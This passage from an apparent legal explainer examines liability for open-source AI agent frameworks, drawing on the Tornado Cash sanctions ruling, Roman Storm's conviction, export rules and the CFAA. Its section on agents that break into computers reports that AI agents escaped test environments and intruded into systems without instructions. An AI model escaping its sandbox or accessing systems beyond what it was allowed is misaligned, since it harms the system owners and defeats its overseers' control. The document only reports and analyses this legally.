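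The government argued that the programs were contracts or services, which OFAC's regulations count as property. The district court agreed, comparing the programs to a vending machine, which makes an offer that anyone can accept. The appeals court answered that a vending machine, unlike the programs, has an owner who can unplug it. It also found that the programs were not services, because they involved no human effort and were more like a tool for performing a service.

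The ruling does not establish a right to publish code. The users had lost their free-speech claim in the lower court and did not appeal it. The government had not banned the code as text either, since OFAC had said people could interact with the open-source code as long as they did not use it to move money. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could sanction. It also accepted that its reading left a gap in the law, which it thought Congress should fill.

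OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes the Treasury as citing "novel legal and policy issues" and describing the removal as discretionary. According to its notice (2025), OFAC kept Roman Semenov, one of the founders, on the list because of the North Korean connection. Americans may therefore use the software but still may not do business with Semenov.

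### The trial of Roman Storm

Another founder, Roman Storm, faced criminal charges in New York. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

Prosecutors did not argue that writing the code was enough for a conviction. In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says Storm and the other founders paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits. It also says Storm knew criminals were using the service and kept it running after the FBI publicly linked hundreds of millions of dollars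 in stolen money to North Korea. This is the prosecution's account, and the jury did not convict Storm on all of the charges based on it.

The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial on the two undecided charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison, will begin on April 26, 2027. As of late August 2026, the judge had not ruled on the acquittal request Storm filed in September 2025.

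Storm's lawyers have pointed the judge to a Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music over its service. The ruling helps Storm argue that knowing about misuse is different from taking part in it. But Cox was a civil copyright case, and prosecutors can answer that Tornado Cash was designed to hide where money came from.

Storm also objects that Chainalysis, a company that helped the government build its case, earned fees in 2022 as a Tornado Cash "relayer", an intermediary that helps users withdraw money without revealing who they are. His objection has some merit, because relayers took part in individual withdrawals while the pool software ran by itself. But Chainalysis's role would not be a defence if Storm knowingly ran an illegal business.

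A Dutch court was stricter with a third developer, Alexey Pertsev. In May 2024 it convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, a senior US Justice Department official, tried to reassure programmers by saying that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Developers may find that less reassuring while the department is trying to convict Storm on the remaining charges.

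### Where the comparison with agents fails

| | Tornado Cash pools | An agent framework such as OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the software? | The Ethereum network, automatically | An operator or host, who can turn it off |
| Can the developers change it? | No, not since 2020 | They can change new releases but not existing copies |
| What is it for? | Hiding the source of payments | General chores |
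| Does its operator need a special licence? | Possibly, as a money transmitter | Generally not |

The *Van Loon* ruling gives agents limited protection because it depended on nobody controlling the pools. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their programs may bring them back within OFAC's power. People control a framework that gets new releases every week, and somebody owns its name, its website and the copyright in its code. If a sanctioned company published a fork, OFAC could block that company's property and forbid Americans to pay for its hosted version. It would have much more trouble blocking copies that other people already had, because nobody can recall them.

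Storm's conviction also has little bearing on ordinary maintainers, because it was for running a money transmitting business without a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) therefore advises developers and operators of mixers to find out whether they need one. Most agents do work that doesn't require a licence. Moving customers' money might require one, but whoever ran the payment service would be responsible for getting it.

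The facts prosecutors emphasised could still matter for agents. A host runs the infrastructure, earns money from each subscriber and may see what subscribers do. If it learned that a subscriber was using an agent to empty other people's bank accounts and kept the service going for the fees, it would look much more like Storm than a volunteer maintainer does, who earns nothing from the theft, probably never hears of it and cannot stop it.

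### Agents that break into computers

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and other companies got out of test environments and broke into computer systems, which also raises the question of whether anyone committed a crime. The same question would arise if someone's OpenClaw agent broke into a system.

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To convict someone of unauthorised access, prosecutors must prove that the person meant to do it. According to the Justice Department policy that Johnson quotes, they must be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Even the Act's provision on reckless damage applies only to someone who intentionally got into the computer without permission.

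An operator who tells an agent to break into a company is therefore in the same position as any other hacker. The case is harder when an agent does so without instructions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incidents, they would read like a criminal indictment. That shows how serious the conduct was, but the replacement also supplies the intent that prosecutors would have to prove, because an employee can intend a break-in. The Act applies to people and companies, and no human at the companies had asked for a break-in.

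Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring CFAA charges over these incidents under current law. He also doubts that an AI-specific amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies.

The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees. He argues that the first company whose agents broke into other computers could say it did not know they were able to, but that after several incidents no company can say this. This is a good argument that a company should have taken more care, and it could help a victim who sued for negligence. It is a weaker basis for criminal charges, because knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is not the same as intending a particular break-in. The criminal case would be stronger if a company watched an agent attack a specific target and let it continue.

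Kajunju's reasoning would also be hard to apply to open-source projects. If general knowledge of a danger were enough for a criminal conviction, a project that disclosed its flaws, as OpenClaw does in its advisories, would be at more risk than one that did not.

Software authors can commit a crime by helping hackers on purpose. Taylor Huddleston wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, and sold it on a forum popular with hackers. He admitted that he meant it for malicious use, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to 33 months in prison for aiding computer intrusions, though he was not accused of breaking into any computers himself. Remote control software has many legitimate uses, as agents do, so his intention and his choice of customers mattered more than what the program could do. A forker who removed an agent's safeguards and advertised the result to criminals would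 take a similar risk, but the original maintainer would not unless they knew of the plan and helped.

### The invented chain under these rules

If everyone in the chain is in the United States and the framework uses standard encryption, the volunteer maintainer can publish it without getting a licence, emailing the government or checking who downloads it. The foundation can support the project on the same terms, but should check whom it pays, trains or works with privately.

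The forker has the same freedom if the fork's source code is public. If the code is private, the forker has to classify the fork before sending it abroad. Selling the fork to the American company is not an export, but showing the private source code to one of the company's foreign employees could be one.

The company sells a closed desktop product, so it must classify the product and screen its foreign customers. The product is probably a mass-market item that needs no licence for export to most countries. Shipping the security fix as late as day 60 does not breach export law, and an ordinary fix does not require a new classification.

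The hosting firm's main concern is sanctions. If a sanctioned company buys access, OFAC can penalise the firm even if it did not recognise the name. The firm can reduce this risk by checking new subscribers against the sanctions list and blocking connections from embargoed countries.

Nobody committed a crime under the CFAA when the customer lost files, because the customer installed the agent and gave it access to the folder, and nobody meant to delete anything. If one of the hosting firm's subscribers told an agent to break into a competitor's computers, the subscriber would be committing a crime. The firm could become an accomplice if it found out and deliberately kept helping, but the maintainer would not, having only published the code.
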